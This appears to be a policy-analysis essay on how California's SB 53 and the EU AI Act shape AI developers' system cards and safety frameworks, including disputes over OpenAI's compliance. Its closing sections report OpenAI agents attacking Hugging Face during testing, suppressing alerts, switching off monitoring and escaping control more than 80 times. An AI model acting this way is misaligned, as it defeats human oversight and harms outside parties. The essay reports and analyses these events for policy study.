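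The compute threshold also leaves out some large companies. By the architecture method, Nvidia would have had to train Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 300 trillion tokens to exceed 10^26 operations, around 20 times the number of tokens Meta reported for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning could add to the operation count, but the model is very unlikely to be a frontier model. Nvidia published a card for it anyway, which suggests habit or commercial interest more than legal pressure.

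According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators removed that provision. The remaining compute test is simple and exempts many small companies, but it also allows a developer with efficient methods to build a dangerous model without having to publish anything under the law.

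Europe's main exemption excuses open-source developers from having to produce the technical file and the information for downstream companies. This makes some sense, because anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture and test it. But they can't tell from the download which tests the developer ran before release, and the developer can't recall copies already made.

The EU's exemption for open models ends when a model poses systemic risk. The EU presumes that an open model with 55 billion active parameters poses this risk after about 30 trillion training tokens. A developer that trained such a model on 28 trillion tokens would normally keep the exemption, but at 32 trillion it would need the full technical file and a risk assessment. SB 53 has no such exemption, so an open frontier model needs a transparency report.

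A developer that declines to sign the Code still has all of these EU duties. Maynard notes that xAI published its training-data summary while stating that it hadn't signed the Code. A company that hasn't signed the safety chapter doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report where necessary, because that commitment comes from the Code, not the Act. Meta's public risk reports on Muse Spark therefore go beyond what EU law requires it to publish.

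## How legal status changes what developers write

SB 53 made it only slightly riskier for a developer to mislead people about a model, because general laws against deception already covered voluntary system cards. It had a larger effect on promises, because the state can now seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. The clearest changes to the documents are separate compliance frameworks and headings taken from the statute. The passages that describe a model's dangers seem to have changed much less, though there is little evidence about them.

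### Misleading statements and broken frameworks

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages those risks. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the transparency report, so a statement in a launch post or an interview with the chief executive could also violate them.

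The text that AGORA reproduces excuses a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose a company writes that its model can't help a novice make a nerve agent, and is wrong. If the company ran competent tests and believed the results, the exception probably protects it. If its staff believed the claim but nobody had tested it, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

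The exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest mistake still violates the law. Its good faith might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception in response to opponents' concerns. The law doesn't define a violation, so it is unclear whether a false sentence repeated in a system card, a launch post and a framework is one violation or three.

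For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent of revenue, while the EU maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million. (The alternative EU maximum of €15 million is higher only if turnover is below €500 million.) But the EU fines enforce duties in the AI Act, such as keeping the technical file and answering the AI Office truthfully. The Act doesn't require a system card, so these fines should mostly affect what developers write in their confidential documents.

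### Laws that already covered voluntary cards

A developer that lied in a 2023 system card could already have faced a lawsuit. US consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, including deceptive statements that a company had no duty to publish. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations.

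States have similar laws. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI, citing the state's trade practices law and accusing the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November. Those cases concern harm to children, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement of paranoia and violence, which mostly fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Developers voluntarily cover several of these subjects in system cards. The voluntary parts of a card may therefore carry as much legal risk as the parts SB 53 requires.

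US securities law also bars materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. Unlike SB 53, it lets investors sue, but they can't win just by proving that a statement was wrong.

SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a company could publish every required item and still face a suit for deception. SB 53 also makes a company's promises easier to enforce. In a deception case, the state usually has to show that a statement was likely to mislead people. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before each release and then skips it, SB 53 lets the attorney general sue over the skipped test itself.

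Voluntary cards already carried legal risk, so a modest extra penalty for false statements should change their wording only slightly. A cautious lawyer would change more in the framework than in the cards.

### How a cautious company would redraft

Each rule gives a company a reason to write differently.

| Rule | Safest way to write |
|---|---|
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Hedge each claim, give the evidence for it, and cut reassurance that no test supports |
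| Compliance with the framework | Promise less, or attach conditions to each promise |
| A list of items for the transparency report | Use the statute's own words as headings |
| A framework that the developer writes and designates itself | Keep the binding document apart from more ambitious policies |
| EU fines for misleading replies to the AI Office | Check facts more carefully before filing |

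Some of these changes would help readers. For example, a claim about biological risk is easier to judge when the evidence is beside it. Weaker promises in a company's framework would leave readers worse off, because they use the framework to judge whether the company did what it should have.

Keeping two documents could also limit a company's legal risk. If it designates a short compliance document as its SB 53 framework and keeps a separate, stricter policy, breaking the stricter policy doesn't in itself break SB 53. The company could still violate the law if it had claimed to be following that policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything it says about managing catastrophic risk.

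xAI used the statutory headings in its April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, but it didn't keep up even this simple change. Its July card for Grok 4.5 had no list of languages.

The law firm ZwillGen advised in October 2025 that developers might have to update existing model cards to make them as specific as SB 53 required, and warned that misleading disclosures could now lead to civil liability. But the Assembly committee had noted a month earlier that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The statute's text fits the committee's description better, so a company can satisfy the law with fairly general statements.

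### Two OpenAI cards

OpenAI released the coding models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. SB 53 took effect between the two releases. The introduction to each system card summarizes the model's dangerous capabilities in a few sentences, using the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Treated as High, with the safeguards used for GPT-5 | Treated as High, with the safeguards used for the GPT-5 family |
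| AI self-improvement | "does not reach High capability" | "does not reach High capability" |
| Cybersecurity | "does not reach High capability" | Treated as High, without "definitive evidence" that it is |
| Hedging | A forecast that models would soon reach High in cybersecurity | An admission that the evidence was inconclusive |
| Mention of a law | None | None |

OpenAI kept nearly the same wording where the rating did not change. Both cards use the same nine words about self-improvement, and their sentences about biology differ only in how they refer to earlier models.

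OpenAI's statement about cybersecurity went from unqualified to hedged, and the new version avoided claiming more than the company's tests had shown. The hedge looks like an existing habit, though a lawyer worried about SB 53 might well have written it. OpenAI had used almost the same wording for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, before the governor signed SB 53. It said then that it lacked definitive evidence of High capability and was activating the safeguards as a precaution. It needed the hedge for cybersecurity in 2026 because the new model was better at hacking.

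Two short passages are a small sample, and a company could have changed its wording elsewhere in a long card. A better test would compare whole chapters from several developers, using models whose risk ratings hadn't changed, so that new capabilities couldn't explain changes in wording.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity risk, which committed the company to extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these include safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, saying the company didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release.

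OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had included a statement in the system card to clarify the meaning.

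Companies rarely explain in public why they put a particular sentence in a system card. OpenAI used this one to interpret its framework, which it now had a legal duty to follow. SB 53 could plausibly have influenced the drafting, but OpenAI didn't give the law as its reason, and a company might clarify an ambiguous policy anyway.

The defence also depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it didn't, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It has also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

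OpenAI lacked definitive evidence about hacking and assumed the higher level of risk, but it accepted the lower level for autonomy even though it had no definitive test. Its proxy tests may have justified the difference, but the autonomy decision deserved closer scrutiny because it spared OpenAI the additional safeguards.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, rejected the claim of ambiguity. He wrote that OpenAI seemed unwilling to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

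The good-faith exception might protect what OpenAI wrote in the card, if its reading of the framework was honest and reasonable. The exception wouldn't settle whether the company had complied with the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, probably without much help from SB 53, which has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous promise.

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, and this rule might apply if the clarification actually changed the framework. On a plain reading, a company could change a rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 5 March and publish the revised framework on 31 March. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require developers to do so.

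The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws. As far as is publicly known, it hasn't acted on the allegation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks for so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it, describe it honestly and change it when needed. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's card with its framework because the framework contained a fairly specific rule. A vaguer framework would have given them much less to check, which gives other companies a reason to avoid specific commitments. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

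The Midas Project made a second accusation against OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so for its Astra models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does contain risk assessments and their results. That doesn't fully answer the accusation, because a developer can provide everything on California's list and still break a further promise in its own framework.

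### Separate documents for legal duties

OpenAI published its SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, three months after the first accusation. A breach of the older Preparedness Framework may now be harder to challenge under the law, depending on how much of it the new document incorporates. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the new document to make such challenges harder, because the document also covers the company's EU duties, and the AI Office was due to gain its enforcement powers in August.

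Anthropic had already separated its Frontier Compliance Framework from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute reports that the compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has removed the first three from the portal where it hosts the document, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

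The revisions section of Anthropic's compliance framework closely follows SB 53's wording. In it, Anthropic promises a justification within 30 days of any material update, as well as a changelog, which SB 53 doesn't require.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a cleaner test of how the law affects drafting, because it is written for an imaginary developer and no new model or product launch can explain its changes. METR revised it between August and November 2025, after California had enacted SB 53. The revision added a key showing which passages come from the EU Code of Practice, which from SB 53 and which from neither, as well as a footnote quoting the statute. It also added sections on risk reports for internal use and on a changelog. The section on risk reports matches California's requirement that developers send the state summaries of risk from internal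 use, while the changelog section fits the EU Code at least as well as SB 53.

SB 53 prompted METR to add a subject, as the obligation view predicts. However, METR had little reason to weaken anything, because its imaginary developer couldn't face a penalty. The August version was already based mainly on the EU Code, so comparing it with the November version shows only what California added to a document that METR had written with legal duties in mind. METR stated that the November version did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements".

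In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. By Zhu's count, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework without explaining the connection in its account of the revision.

SB 53 is a poor explanation for why Anthropic weakened its commitments. The company had also weakened 47 commitments and strengthened ten when it moved from version 1.0 to version 2.0, well before SB 53 existed. In 2026, it explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally. The law may still have influenced where Anthropic put its promises, and a lawyer trying to limit exposure under it might have recommended some of these changes.

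### Changes that developers don't announce

SB 53's 30-day rule should help readers follow such revisions. Zhu tested how much readers can learn from developers' own accounts. He collected the 43 available versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, then traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies, which produced 710 entries. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company.

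For each material change, Zhu asked whether people who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the 12 revisions had such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

Readers could not have fully identified 252 of those changes, or 64 percent. For 134 of the 252, the developer had mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not the direction or substance of the change. For the other 118, or 30 percent of the total, it had given no indication of the change. Developers were more open about strengthening commitments than weakening them, failing to fully identify 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment and 70 percent of those that weakened one.

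One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research, for example, originally referred to a model "substantially accelerating" progress and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. The revised version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Zhu also separated the revisions made before SB 53 took effect from those made after. Adding up his results for each revision gives a fuller comparison.

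| | Before 1 January 2026 | After 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions traced | 6 | 6 |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Commitments added | 52 | 121 |
| Changes not fully identified, where the developer gave an account | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Changes not mentioned even in general terms | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) |

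Under the duty to comply, the share of changed existing commitments that were weakened fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent. That share should have risen if the duty had made companies promise less. Companies also added more than twice as many new commitments as before, but Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of the 121 additions, so the increase doesn't show a general trend. Still, these figures give little support to the fear that legal status would quickly lead companies to remove their commitments from the frameworks.

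The figures give less support to the 30-day rule, since developers' accounts of their framework changes became no clearer after it took effect. The last two rows cover only three revisions before 2026 and five after, too few to show that the law made the accounts less clear, and SB 53 may not apply to all of the companies. But a justification explains why a framework changed and need not list the changes, so a company could comply with the rule and still leave readers to find the changes themselves.

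xAI didn't provide even that. Zhu traced 44 material changes between its December 2025 and June 2026 frameworks, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and found no account of the revision. SB 53 almost certainly covers xAI. Unless the company published a justification that Zhu missed, or the changes together weren't "material" in the statute's undefined sense, it is hard to see how it complied. This could be a more straightforward case for the attorney general than the dispute over OpenAI's wording, because it doesn't depend on how autonomous a model is.

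Claude models did the study's first round of coding and all its reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the coding rules, settled the disagreements himself. No other person coded the changes independently, which is a serious weakness. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account identified a change fully or only in part, so the 64 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The figure also depends on how finely the study divides a framework. It fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments.

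He proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. A redline, a copy that marks every edit, would also satisfy the duty. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its policy, though it didn't for version 3.0. The redline for the next version, 3.1, marked all five material changes, while readers could fully identify only three from Anthropic's two written accounts. Redlines take almost no effort to produce, so a requirement to publish them would be easy to justify.

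### California's case against OpenAI

California's biggest legal action over AI safety in 2026 began with OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face during testing in July, not with a release report. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's criteria for Critical cyber capability, a level that requires safeguards before development can continue. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this.

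Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack, and that Senator Wiener considered this a mistake. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly committee, one of the concessions to the bill's opponents was to narrow some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

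OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

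California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a breach of another statute.

Several of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the older laws offer stronger remedies. According to Boone, Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. SB 53 provides only for penalties, so the older laws would probably have been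 the better choice even if SB 53 clearly covered the attack.

Bonta also used OpenAI's publications against it. He cited its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that candid reports are dangerous, as the sceptics warned. This risk comes at least partly from the older laws, so it would exist even if California had never required transparency reports.

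Saying less wouldn't have protected OpenAI either, since Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency. He says it answered his subpoenas largely with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri cited similar publications in the company's defence, telling Boone that it had released detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

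Officials may publish even what a company tells them privately. In the complaint, Bonta disclosed that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
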